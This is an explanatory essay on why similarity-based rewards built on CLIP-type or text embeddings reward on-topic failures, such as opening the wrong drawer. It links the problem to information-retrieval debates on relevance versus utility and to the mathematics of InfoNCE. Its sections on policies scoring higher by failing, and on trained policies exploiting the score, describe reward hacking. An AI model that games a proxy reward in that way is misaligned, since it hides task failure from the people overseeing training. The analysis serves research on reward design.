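# Why similarity-based rewards confuse what is relevant with what is correct

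## How a similarity score is turned into a reward

A similarity reward scores an AI agent by how closely its behaviour, or the text it writes, resembles an instruction or a reference answer. A neural network turns both into lists of numbers, called embeddings, a formula measures how close the lists are, and a training program adjusts the agent to score higher. Developers also use such scores to check the answers of finished software. *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, a documentation page for LlamaIndex, a toolkit that connects language models to collections of documents, compares the answer "The sky is yellow" with the reference "The sky is blue" and gets a score of 0.918. The answer passes the example's cutoff of 0.6 and would also pass the toolkit's default of 0.8. The page warns that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because embedding similarity "primarily captures the notion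 of 'relevancy'", and both sentences are about the sky and colours.

Topical relevance is whether something is about the subject of the request. Correctness is whether the answer is true or, for an agent that acts, whether it in fact did the instructed task. "The sky is yellow" is relevant and incorrect, which makes it an on-topic failure: output or behaviour that concerns the right subject but doesn't do the task. An off-topic failure also fails, but has little to do with the task. The same documentation comes close to one with a reply that apologises for lacking the context to answer and never mentions the sky. It scores 0.722 and fails at the 0.8 cutoff. (That run used a different network and a longer reference, so 0.722 and 0.918 don't lie on one scale.)

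*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) labels robot attempts using the simulator's record of joints and contacts, so the labels don't depend on how anything looks to a camera. In one task the robot must open the middle drawer by at least 54 mm. If it fails and instead pulls the upper drawer, which starts partly open, more than 20 mm further, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure, which is a clear example of an on-topic failure. In a second task the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, and the wrong-object failure is to stack a blue or nearly red decoy. All other failures go into one residual class. This class may include on-topic failures too, because an attempt can be more or less relevant to a task that it either completes or doesn't. For example, a robot that opens the middle drawer by only 30 mm has failed, but its action was still relevant to the task.

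### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network, the encoder, produces to represent an image, a video or a text. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trains agents in the video game Minecraft and uses an encoder that turns each frame into 512 numbers. These numbers define an arrow from the origin to a point in 512-dimensional space. A good encoder gives inputs with related content arrows that point in similar directions.

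Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows $u$ and $v$ agree in direction:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom divides out the arrows' lengths. The result is 1 for arrows in the same direction, 0 for arrows at a right angle and −1 for arrows in opposite directions.

Suppose an encoder represents instructions and pictures as two-dimensional vectors. It places the instruction "open the middle drawer" at (4, 3) and a picture of the upper drawer standing open at (3, 4). Their dot product is 4 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 24 and both vectors have length 5, so their cosine similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. A picture of the middle drawer standing open, at (1, 1), scores 7/(5 × 1.414) = 0.99, and a picture of the ceiling, at (−3, 4), scores 0. Doubling the upper-drawer picture's coordinates to (6, 8) would leave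 its score at 0.96, because only direction counts. These coordinates are invented, but they illustrate how both drawer pictures can score far above the ceiling while the correct drawer scores only 0.03 above the wrong one.

When an encoder scales all its embeddings to length 1, the cosine is the dot product $u\cdot v$ (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*, a survey of reinforcement learning methods). Many of the formulas below write the cosine this way.

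To compare a picture with a sentence, both must be represented as vectors in the same space, which an image network and a text network trained separately would not share. CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), which OpenAI released in 2021, provides a shared space by training an image encoder and a text encoder together on pairs of images and captions. This training is contrastive, meaning that it raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs. Any pair of networks built this way, for images or videos, is a CLIP-type encoder.

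For videos, the encoder also has to merge many frames into one embedding. MineCLIP, the encoder of Fan and colleagues, takes 16 frames at a time, and its simplest version averages their embeddings. Averaging ignores order, so a clip of a drawer opening would get exactly the same embedding as the same clip run backwards, in which the drawer closes. A second version of MineCLIP uses a small network that can take account of order.

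### Policy, reward and return

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and a reward function returns a number. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses its actions. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, and the return is the sum of the rewards in it, with later rewards usually counting for less:

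$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Training adjusts the policy to increase its expected return. For a language model, an episode can be a single step. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (2025) treats a prompt and the model's complete answer this way, so the return is just the reward for that answer.

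In this procedure, only the reward distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one. If opening the upper drawer and opening the middle drawer receive the same reward, training does not favour the middle one.

Much of the appeal of similarity is that it avoids the tedious work of writing a reward function by hand. For the task "hunt a cow", the hand-written reward in *MineDojo* adds 5 for each valid attack, 200 for a successful hunt, and a bonus whenever the agent gets closer to the cow than it has been so far. The closest distance resets after each hit because the cow runs away. The distance comes from a sensor with access to the simulator's true state, which a player looking at the screen wouldn't have. Each task needs its own formula, and some tasks don't have an obvious one. "Find an ocean" has no coded test of success because the simulator doesn't hold the exact location of an ocean. Baumli,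 Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, describe the same problem with building a house. The simulator's variables describe the world completely, but it's hard to write code that uses them to decide whether a house is there.

People could supply the judgement instead, by rating attempts or demonstrating the task. Ratings are expensive, and *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) notes that learning from demonstrations can require expert operators to record thousands of them. A similarity reward needs much less human effort. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) specifies a task for a simulated robot with the single phrase "a humanoid robot kneeling".

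A reward that is zero until the agent succeeds gives an untrained agent almost nothing to learn from. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (Adeniji, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason for using image-text scores instead. A similarity score can be computed for every frame, including those of failed attempts, and it can rise as the agent gets nearer to the goal. OpenAI's *Graders*, a guide to scoring the outputs of language models, likewise recommends a score that changes gradually over a pass-or-fail mark. But partial credit helps only if it goes to behaviour that leads towards the task, and credit for opening the wrong drawer is a false positive reward.

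### Five ways to build the reward

The plainest construction embeds the instruction once, embeds every frame $o_t$ of the episode, and pays the cosine:

$$r_t=\cos\big(f(o_t),\,g(l)\big)$$

where $f$ is the image encoder, $g$ the text encoder and $l$ the instruction. Rocamonde and colleagues start from this form. It rests on an assumption that Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, state outright: high similarity between observation and goal implies that the agent has achieved the goal. That is very nearly the inference the LlamaIndex documentation warns against.

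A raw cosine also has no natural zero, and one way around this is to ask which of several instructions fits the frame best. Baumli and colleagues compare the frame with the real instruction and a set of others, and turn the similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

$$p_t=\frac{\exp\big(\cos(f(o_t),g(l))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{l'}\exp\big(\cos(f(o_t),g(l'))/\tau\big)},\qquad r_t=\begin{cases}1,& p_t>\beta\\0,&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

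The sum runs over all the instructions in the set, including the real one. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly small differences count, and $\beta$ is the threshold. The episode ends as soon as the reward is 1, so a false positive gives the agent the full reward and stops it before it can do the task.

What this reward can tell apart depends on which alternatives are in the set. Take a frame of the wrong drawer standing open, with invented cosines of 0.29 to "open the middle drawer", 0.30 to "open the upper drawer" and 0.20 to "pick up the cup", and a temperature of 0.01. If the set holds only the middle drawer and the cup, the middle drawer gets a probability of 0.9999 and the reward fires. Add the upper drawer, and the probability drops to 0.27. The frame and the encoder are the same in both cases. Baumli and colleagues draw their alternatives at random from the tasks possible in the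 environment and keep them fixed during training. Fan and colleagues set "shear a sheep" against prompts such as "milk a cow", "hunt a cow" and "hunt a sheep", the last of which shares the animal and differs in the deed. Their version keeps the reward graded. It subtracts the probability of a blind guess among $N$ prompts and cuts off anything negative:

$$r_t=\max\big(p_t-\tfrac{1}{N},\,0\big)$$

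With four prompts, a probability of 0.60 earns 0.35.

Some tasks don't show in any single frame. Sontakke and colleagues therefore wait until the episode is over, embed a video of the whole attempt, and pay once:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0,& t<T\\ z^{d}\cdot z^{v},& t=T\end{cases}$$

Here $z^{v}$ is the embedding of the video and $z^{d}$ that of the task description, which can be a sentence or a video of somebody doing the task. The product isn't normalized, so unlike a cosine it also depends on the lengths of the vectors. The agent gets one number for a whole attempt instead of a graded signal at every step. An attempt has 128 observations, which the method thins to 32 frames before scoring. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) also gives the reward at the end, but compares the robot's last frames with stored embeddings of successful end states. If $d$ is the average squared distance from a frame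 to its nearest stored successes, that frame scores $\exp(-d/\tau)$. The reward is the lowest score among the last few frames, so one high-scoring frame isn't enough. The score lies between 0 and 1, but the paper says it isn't a calibrated probability of success.

Most of what a camera sees in a kitchen is kitchen, whether or not the robot has done anything, and that shared background can swamp the part that matters. Cui and colleagues subtract it. They compare the change since the first frame with the change the user wants:

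$$s_t=\cos\big(f(o_t)-f(o_0),\; f(g_1)-f(g_0)\big)$$

where $g_0$ and $g_1$ are, say, pictures of a closed and an open microwave. (They also try a distance in place of the cosine.) Suppose the embedding of the untouched kitchen is (10, 0, 0), with the middle drawer open it is (10, 1, 0), and with the upper drawer open (10, 0, 1). Measured against the picture of the open middle drawer, the raw cosine is 0.995 for the untouched kitchen and 0.990 for the wrong drawer, so everything looks like success. After the subtraction the right drawer scores 1 and the wrong one 0. But I have given the two drawers different directions by construction, and an encoder that represents both as "a drawer is open" would give the same score to both after the subtraction too.

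Other methods measure change from one step to the next. For tasks about things that don't move, such as finding a portal, Fan and colleagues set the reward to the change in score, $r_t=p_t-p_{t-1}$. Without discounting, these differences add up to $p_T-p_0$, the final score minus the initial one, whatever happened in between. An agent that stands still and stares at the portal would receive the full score at every step under a per-frame reward, but nothing more under this one. *Dejavu* (2025), a method for robots, rewards both the similarity itself, with a weight of 0.1, and any rise in it, with a weight of 20. It also subtracts a penalty for steps that bring little or no rise. Adeniji and colleagues use a trained network that takes the first frame, the current frame and the instruction, and scores how well the instruction explains what happened between the two frames.

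When the output is text, the reference is usually text as well. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) takes the cosine $s$ between the generated text and a reference, pays nothing up to a threshold $\tau$, and stretches the rest to run from 0 to 1:

$$r=\begin{cases}0,& s\le\tau\\[2pt] \dfrac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},& s>\tau\end{cases}$$

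Similarity rewards are attractive because a good paraphrase earns as much as the reference wording. But with LlamaIndex's score and a threshold of 0.6, the wrong answer "The sky is yellow" would earn 0.79 out of 1, and even with a threshold of 0.8 it would earn 0.59. In *PGSRM* the reference is a stronger language model's answer, so any mistake in that answer becomes part of the target. *Shaping Explanations* (2025) subtracts a baseline cosine and multiplies the remainder by 4, because explanations generally score high against one another regardless of content. It also gives a separate reward of 1 when the final answer exactly matches the right one, so the reward for being correct doesn't depend on the cosine alone.

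Text similarity can also reward agents that act, if something describes their actions in words. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, caption each step of an agent in a simulated world and compare the caption with a goal proposed by a language model. The agent's reward is the cosine similarity between the two if it is above a threshold, and zero otherwise. If a caption left out which drawer a robot opened, the score could not reflect that it opened the wrong one.

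Commercial training services have mostly offered older similarity measures, which count shared words or characters and don't use embeddings. OpenAI lists cosine similarity among its text graders but allows it only for evaluation, and it is now phasing the graders out. Microsoft's documentation for reinforcement fine-tuning lists fuzzy string matching and word-overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, but not cosine similarity. Word overlap has the same weakness in a cruder form. "The sky is yellow" shares three of its four words with "The sky is blue", so it scores 0.75 on the simplest version of ROUGE.

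## Relevance and usefulness in information retrieval theory

Information retrieval is the study of how to find the documents a person needs in a large collection. By 1958, its researchers had noticed that an on-topic document isn't always useful. That year, Brian Vickery distinguished "relevance to a subject" from "user relevance", which depends on what the person needs, according to Mizzaro's *Relevance* (1997), a survey of about 160 papers on the concept. This literature usually calls usefulness "utility", meaning whether a document helps the person who asked for it reach their goal. Search engines and similarity rewards both compute how well something matches a request, so the long debate over relevance and utility bears on what a match can establish in either case.

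### Cooper's definition of relevance

In 1971 William Cooper tried to pin relevance down with formal logic. He began with stored sentences instead of whole documents. A sentence $s$ is relevant to a statement $r$ if it belongs to a minimal set of premises from which $r$ follows. In symbols, adapted from Mizzaro:

$$\text{Relevant}(s,r)\iff \exists M\,\big(s\in M,\;\; M\models r,\;\; M\setminus\{s\}\not\models r\big)$$

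Here $M$ is a set of stored sentences, $\models$ means "entails", and $M\setminus\{s\}$ is $M$ without $s$. Without the last condition, any sentence would count as relevant, because one could add it to a set that already entails $r$. A yes-or-no question stands for two statements, $r$ and its negation, and a sentence is relevant to the question if it is relevant to either. A document is relevant if at least one of its sentences is.

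For the question "Is hydrogen a halogen?", a collection might contain "Hydrogen is in group 1 of the periodic table" and "No element in group 1 is a halogen". Together these sentences entail the answer no, and neither does so alone, so both are relevant. "Hydrogen is the lightest element" is also about hydrogen, but it doesn't help settle the question, so it isn't relevant unless another stored sentence connects lightness with halogens. Cooper's logical relevance is therefore narrower than sharing a subject, although Mizzaro and others treat it as a form of topicality.

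The definition doesn't require a relevant sentence to be true. Suppose the collection also contains "Hydrogen is a halogen". That sentence by itself entails the answer "yes", so it is relevant too. More generally, a factual statement and its denial are both relevant to the question of whether the statement is true, because each entails one of the two possible answers. Only one of them can be true, so even a program that measured Cooper's relevance perfectly couldn't use it to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

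Cooper treated accuracy as part of a document's utility, which he thought also depends on its topic, credibility, date, author and publisher, among other things. Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that users' own valuation of what a system gives them would be a near-ideal measure of the system, if someone could quantify it properly. In a sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II*, Cooper (1973) expressed that value in "utiles", such as the dollars that users would have given up to use the system.

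Cooper conceded that this procedure was impractical, so evaluators would need an easier substitute. Cooper suggested choosing one either by listing the simplifying assumptions that lead from the ideal measure to the substitute and asking how reasonable they are, or by running experiments to see whether the two give similar results. A similarity reward is also a substitute. It assumes that similarity to the goal means success, and the example of the wrong drawer is a good reason to doubt this. Evaluators can also test the reward experimentally by comparing its scores with a record of which attempts succeeded.

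Users' own valuation is also a problem, because people can be happy with a bad result. In *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, Soergel replied to Cooper that improvement in the user's task performance is a much more appropriate measure of utility than satisfaction. Reference librarians, for example, typically searched until they had an apparent answer and almost never tested it against another source, as White describes in *Patrick Wilson*, an introduction to the work of a philosopher turned librarian. Independent checks quite often found errors that neither the librarians nor their customers had suspected.

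### Wilson's situational relevance

Patrick Wilson, Cooper's colleague at Berkeley, proposed in 1973 that relevance depends on a particular person's situation. He replaced strict entailment with inductive logic, in which evidence makes a belief more or less probable. He also limited relevance to the person's concerns, meaning matters where they prefer one state of affairs to another.

White explains the idea with a bank balance. Suppose you believe that you have at least $150 in the bank, and you would rather have $150 or more than any smaller amount. The message "Your bank balance today is at least $150" is directly relevant because it is a possible answer to your question and raises the probability of your belief. The message "Your check for $175 has just bounced" doesn't answer the question, but it greatly lowers that probability, so it is indirectly relevant. A leaflet on how banks calculate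 balances would be on the subject but have no situational relevance to this concern.

Wilson also found opposite cases in his own reading, where something useful was off the subject. He once came across a paper about misleading metaphors in linguistics and found it enormously useful for problems in information science. No subject search on those problems would have led him to the paper.

Wilson also distinguished a weak sense of "information", which covers any content, including misinformation, from a strong sense, which covers only what is true. His ideal system would give people answers that somebody had already evaluated, so that they were as true or as well supported as possible. Evaluating answers is a separate job from finding ones that bear on a person's concern. A system that only found such answers could give you a false statement about your bank balance, and you would have every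 reason to act on it.

By the 1990s researchers had proposed so many varieties of relevance that Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, sorted them into five kinds:

| Kind of relevance | What the retrieved text has to match | Typical criteria |
|---|---|---|
| System or algorithmic | the query, by the system's own procedure | how well the procedure infers relevance |
| Topical | the subject of the query | aboutness |
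| Cognitive | what the user knows and wants to know | novelty, informativeness, quality |
| Situational, or utility | the task or problem at hand | usefulness for a decision, solving the problem |
| Motivational | the user's goals and intentions | satisfaction, success |

A cosine between two embeddings belongs in the top row because a procedure computes it from a pair of inputs. People have to check whether a high cosine also means topical relevance or utility. Correctness has no row of its own, but it is included as part of information quality and as one of the reasons a text helps with a problem.

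Saracevic's later review describes a dispute over whether the other kinds of relevance depend on topical relevance. Soergel held that they do. In his scheme, as Saracevic (2007) reports it, a document is topically relevant if it can help to answer the question, pertinent if the user can also understand and use it, and useful if it also gives the user something new. Stephen Harter disagreed, and gave examples of articles that weren't on his topic but were still relevant to his research.

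### Why the field optimised topical relevance anyway

Most retrieval research continued to optimise topical relevance, mainly because it is easier to judge than utility. An assessor can tell whether a query and a document share a subject by reading them. To judge utility, the assessor would also have to know who is asking, what for, and what that person has already read. *Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, gives this ease of annotation as the reason topical relevance was the dominant target for decades. David Ellis called the difficulty a "paradox of relevance" in 1984. In Mizzaro's summary, the closer researchers come to the "real" relevance, the less they can measure it.

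Wilson, who wanted libraries to index books by their uses, came to much the same conclusion. A book on chimpanzees could help someone who studies how children form concepts, but an indexer would record that use only if it happened to occur to them. Indexing by use would require guessing future uses, which Wilson thought people aren't very good at. Libraries kept indexing by subject because ordinary staff could do it quickly for every book.

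People disagree even about topical relevance. Lesk and Salton found in 1968 that the people who had made a request and outside judges agreed on relevance only about 30% of the time. But their data also supported the view that such disagreements don't change which retrieval method performs better. Researchers could still compare methods using a fixed set of queries, documents and judgments, as they did from the Cranfield experiments of the late 1950s to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an annual evaluation that began in 1992. Saracevic calls this approach "user blind", because it includes nothing about the user except the query. Proposals to replace topical relevance with utility did not succeed. Saracevic grants that retrieval researchers chose perhaps the simplest kind of relevance, but adds that retrieval has been a proven success within that model.

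Web search engines later came closer to measuring utility by tracking clicks and the time people spend on a page. These signals are inexpensive to collect and come from real searchers, but they are still indirect, since someone can spend ten minutes on a page that is wrong.

The argument for topical relevance resembles the argument for similarity rewards. In both cases, the easier measure can be applied to everything, while the accurate one needs separate work for each book or task. Retrieval has done well with the easier measure, so this section examines what the theory behind that choice guarantees.

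### The probability ranking principle and the cluster hypothesis

The probability ranking principle is the standard justification for sorting search results by a score. It holds that a system serves its user best if it ranks documents in order of decreasing probability of relevance to that user, and estimates the probabilities as accurately as its data allow. The reasoning is short. If the user reads the first $n$ documents and document $i$ has probability $p_i$ of being relevant, the expected number of relevant documents read is

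$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

and the way to make this sum as large as possible is to put the $n$ highest probabilities first.

Robertson (1977), in *THE PROBABILITY RANKING PRINCIPLE IN IR*, showed that the principle holds only under certain assumptions. Its main problem is that it treats each document separately. Two copies of the same report may both have a high probability of relevance, but a user who has read one gains nothing from the other. Gordon and Lenk later listed three conditions, which Mizzaro reports: the scores must be actual probabilities of relevance, these probabilities must be known with certainty, and the user's judgments of different documents must be independent.

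The sum is calculated the same way whatever property the probabilities refer to, and Robertson states the principle for "relevance or usefulness". But the choice of property can change the ranking. Suppose document A has a 0.9 chance of being on topic and a 0.3 chance of being useful, and document B has chances of 0.7 and 0.6. Ranking by topical relevance puts A first, while ranking by usefulness puts B first. Each ranking is optimal for its own target, but the principle doesn't imply that the best ranking by topic will also be the best by usefulness.

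The cluster hypothesis connects relevance with similarity. It holds that documents which lie close together tend to be relevant to the same requests. For a request $q$ and two similar documents $d_1$ and $d_2$, this means roughly that

$$P(d_2\text{ relevant to }q\mid d_1\text{ relevant to }q)\;>\;P(d_2\text{ relevant to }q)$$

(The hypothesis sits awkwardly with the ranking principle, which needs the relevance of one document to be independent of the relevance of another.)

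The hypothesis applies almost directly when a program scores a generated answer against a reference answer, as LlamaIndex's evaluator does. The reference is a document known to be relevant to the question, so a generated answer close to it is probably relevant too. Scoring a video against an instruction also requires assuming that a request lies close to the things relevant to it, because the instruction is itself the request.

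The cluster hypothesis concerns only relevance. Under Cooper's definition, a statement and its denial are relevant to the same question. An encoder that put both at the same point would therefore fit the hypothesis perfectly, but its similarity scores would not indicate which was true. A parallel hypothesis, that similar answers tend to be equally correct, may hold for some collections and tasks, but it needs evidence other than the success of search engines.

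How much this matters depends on how often on-topic things are wrong. If everything correct is also on topic, as Soergel's scheme would suggest, then

$$P(\text{correct})=P(\text{on topic})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{on topic})$$

A relevance score is evidence about whether an answer is on topic. If nine in ten on-topic answers are correct, a program that accepts all of them will be right 90% of the time, so relevance is a decent stand-in for correctness. If only three in ten are correct, the same program with the same encoder will be wrong 70% of the time. A robot facing a single drawer is probably in the first situation, and one facing three identical drawers is closer to the second.

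### Measurements of the gap

In the early 1990s, Louise Su compared 20 measures of retrieval performance in working conditions and asked users how successful their searches had been overall. Seven of the measures correlated with their answers. Mizzaro notes that precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, was not one of them. This is striking because precision is one of the two measures the field has relied on since the 1950s.

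Newer evidence comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and puts them into a language model's prompt, and the model then writes an answer. This arrangement makes utility easier to measure, because a researcher can run the model with and without the documents and compare the answers. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They used two TREC query sets, of 43 and 54 queries, for which human assessors had judged passages in depth, and a larger set of 6,980 queries with few judgments each. They define the utility of a set of retrieved passages as the relative change in answer quality $Q$:

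$$U=\frac{Q_{\text{with passages}}-Q_{\text{without}}}{Q_{\text{without}}}$$

They compared two search methods with two artificial extremes. BM25 matches words, and MonoT5 is a neural network that re-sorts BM25's best 100 results. At the extremes, the researchers gave the model only passages that assessors had judged relevant, or only passages that assessors had rejected. On the 2019 queries the average utility was as follows:

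| Passages in the prompt | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged relevant only | +10.3% | +12.5% | +14.2% | +15.2% |
| Chosen by MonoT5 | +11.6% | +9.9% | +12.0% | +12.0% |
| Chosen by BM25 | +5.8% | +10.0% | +10.7% | +10.0% |
| Judged non-relevant only | −3.6% | −0.6% | −0.3% | +0.1% |

On average, topically relevant passages improve the answers considerably, while rejected ones have no effect or make them slightly worse. Assessors mostly see passages that some search system ranked highly, so many of the rejected ones are probably near misses rather than random text. The 3.6% loss with two such passages is a mild case of distraction. Tian and colleagues cite earlier work by Sauchuk and colleagues, which reported a substantial loss from non-relevant documents in older systems that combined search with language processing.

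The connection is much weaker for single queries. Tian and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the relevance of the retrieved passages and their utility, query by query, and it shrank as the number of passages grew, even though average utility kept rising. They suggest that longer lists include more non-relevant passages, which weakens the correlation. Some queries had highly relevant passages but poor results, while the researchers found no evidence of large gains from passages of low relevance. This pattern is consistent with relevance being nearly necessary for usefulness but far from sufficient, although 97 queries is a small sample for establishing that.

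In this study, $Q$ is itself a similarity score, the highest BERTScore between the model's answer and any passage that assessors judged relevant. BERTScore adds up cosine similarities between the embeddings of individual words and word fragments, so an answer that repeats a relevant passage with one wrong figure could score very well. The experiment therefore shows that relevant input only loosely predicts output that resembles relevant text. It does not show how often that output was correct. The prediction may be loose partly because the score is noisy, or because the model could already answer some questions without help.

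Zhang and colleagues survey other ways of judging utility that come closer to measuring correctness. Some check whether the model's answer exactly matches a known correct answer when it has the document. Others measure how much probability the model assigns to the correct answer once the document is in the prompt. Another method needs no human labels. A strong language model first writes its own answer, then uses it to label documents as useful or not. If that answer is wrong, the model may label a document that supports the mistake as useful. Zhang and colleagues also note that a document is less useful to a model that already has the information in it, and that the same document can be redundant in one set and supply a missing step in another. The cosine similarity between the query and the document is the same in all of these cases.

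The Health Misinformation tracks at TREC drew the clearest distinction between usefulness and correctness by having assessors judge them separately. A web page can be useful for answering a medical question, because it addresses the question fully and clearly, and still recommend a treatment that doesn't work. Such a page could do harm because it is on topic, whereas a page about an unrelated illness would only waste the reader's time.

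### From documents to behaviour

This theory can be applied to rewards by treating the instruction as the request and the agent's attempt as the document. The similarity score is then algorithmic relevance, and task success is utility. Parts of this mapping are already in the literature. Soergel measured utility by task performance. Zhang and colleagues describe language models trained by reinforcement learning to write search queries, with utility as the reward, and LlamaIndex's documentation describes embedding similarity as a measure of relevancy. But Cooper, Wilson and Saracevic wrote about texts and their readers. Treating a robot's behaviour as a document is an analogy that goes beyond their work, and it holds better in some cases than in others.

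The analogy holds well for the central distinction, since opening the wrong drawer corresponds to a false sentence that bears directly on a question. In one respect, the case for measuring utility is even stronger for rewards than it was for retrieval. Cooper's procedure was impractical because a document's usefulness depends on the reader's aims and prior knowledge. Whether the middle drawer has moved 54 mm doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and Luo and colleagues could read it from the simulator. The difficulty of measuring utility is therefore a weak reason to settle for relevance in such tasks, but it is still a good reason in tasks like finding an ocean, where nobody has written a test of success.

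The analogy is weaker for useful off-topic documents. A finished task is nearly always on topic, so Soergel's scheme fits final outcomes better than it fits documents. But a necessary step may look off topic. If the upper drawer is in the way, the robot may have to close it before opening the middle one, and a frame showing this may not look much like "open the middle drawer". A reward for every frame could then give the step a low score, much as a subject index would have hidden the linguistics paper from Wilson.

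A bigger difference is that a person reads search results and can skip the bad ones. A search can succeed even if nine of its ten results are bad, so the score only needs to bring the right document into the top ten. In reinforcement learning, the training program uses the reward for every attempt, with no reader to discard the failures. If nine in ten highly scored attempts are on-topic failures, it reinforces all nine. Retrieval-augmented generation falls in between, since the language model reads the documents and may ignore a bad one, but the user usually judges only the final answer.

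Rewards also depend on the size of the scores, whereas a ranking depends only on their order. In the previous section's invented drawer example, the right drawer scored 0.99, the wrong drawer 0.96 and the ceiling 0, so the ranking was correct. But a policy that always opens the wrong drawer averages 0.96, while one that opens the right drawer nine times in ten and otherwise ends up pointing the camera at the ceiling averages 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.89. The policy that never succeeds gets the higher reward. An encoder can therefore pass a retrieval test, which only requires it to put the right item first, and still be a bad source of reward.

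Finally, the documents in a test collection do not change in response to a search method's scores. People wrote them for their own reasons, and the cluster hypothesis describes a regularity in such documents. A policy, by contrast, changes during training to raise its score. Web search has a partial counterpart in site owners who rewrite their pages to rank higher, and a ranking method's performance on those pages is a poor guide to its performance on pages written for other reasons. A similarity score that separates success from failure in human demonstrations, or in an untrained robot's attempts, may therefore fail to do so in the attempts of a policy trained on that score.

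## What contrastive training teaches an encoder to score

CLIP-type encoders learn from pictures and the captions people gave them. These data don't record whether a caption is accurate or whether anyone finished a task. Training only teaches the encoder to tell original pairs from mismatched ones, so a high cosine similarity reflects whatever features help it make that distinction.

### The loss and its ideal score

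The standard loss is InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Take a caption $t$ and $N$ pictures. The first picture, $x_1$, belongs to the caption, and the others are random draws from the data. If $s_k$ is the cosine between the caption and picture $x_k$, the loss is

$$L=-\ln\frac{\exp(s_1/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_k/\tau)}$$

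The temperature $\tau$ is close to 0.01 in trained CLIP models, so dividing by it multiplies every cosine by about 100. The fraction is a softmax, as in the reward of Baumli and colleagues, and gives the probability that the first picture is the true one. The negative logarithm is 0 when this probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric* (Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues, 2024) gives CLIP's version in full, which averages this loss with a second one in which the network picks the right caption for a picture.

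The average loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones, which follow from Bayes' rule. Picture $x_k$ is the true one if it came from $p(x\mid t)$, the distribution of pictures that go with the caption, and all the others came from $p(x)$, the distribution of pictures in general:

$$P(k)=\frac{p(x_k\mid t)\prod_{l\neq k}p(x_l)}{\sum_{j}p(x_j\mid t)\prod_{l\neq j}p(x_l)}=\frac{r(x_k,t)}{\sum_j r(x_j,t)}$$

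$$r(x,t)=\frac{p(x\mid t)}{p(x)}=\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}$$

The second fraction for $P(k)$ comes from dividing top and bottom by the product of all the $p(x_l)$. It has the same form as the fraction in the loss, with $r$ in place of $\exp(s/\tau)$. The ideal score is therefore

$$\frac{s(x,t)}{\tau}=\ln\frac{p(x,t)}{p(x)\,p(t)}+c$$

With only the first half of CLIP's loss, the constant $c$ could differ from caption to caption, because a factor shared by all $N$ pictures cancels out of the fraction. The second half makes the constant the same for all pairs. Its value is still unknown, and *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) warns that one can't use an InfoNCE score in a formula that needs the ratio itself. For the same reason, a cosine of 0.30 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of success.

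### Association and topical relevance

The ratio $r$ measures how strongly a picture and a caption are associated. It is 1 if they occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1,000 if they occur together a thousand times as often. Its logarithm is called pointwise mutual information. According to *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator* (Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues, 2025), older word embeddings such as word2vec approximate the same quantity for words that appear near each other.

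The ratio also equals $p(t\mid x)/p(t)$. For a fixed instruction, $p(t)$ is the same for every picture, so the ideal score ranks pictures by how likely people are to put those words next to them. This ranking is closer to topical relevance than to correctness, since people mostly write captions about a picture's subject. For example, the words "open the middle drawer" might well accompany a photo of a closed chest of drawers in a furniture manual, in which case the photo would get a high ideal score even though the drawer is still closed.

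How well the ratio separates two drawers depends on the captions. Suppose a million pairs include 300 pictures with the middle drawer open and 300 with the upper drawer open. Twenty captions read "the middle drawer is open", of which 15 belong to middle-drawer pictures and 5, by mistake, to upper-drawer pictures. Then

$$r_{\text{middle}}=\frac{15/300}{20/1{,}000{,}000}=2500,\qquad r_{\text{upper}}=\frac{5/300}{20/1{,}000{,}000}\approx 833$$

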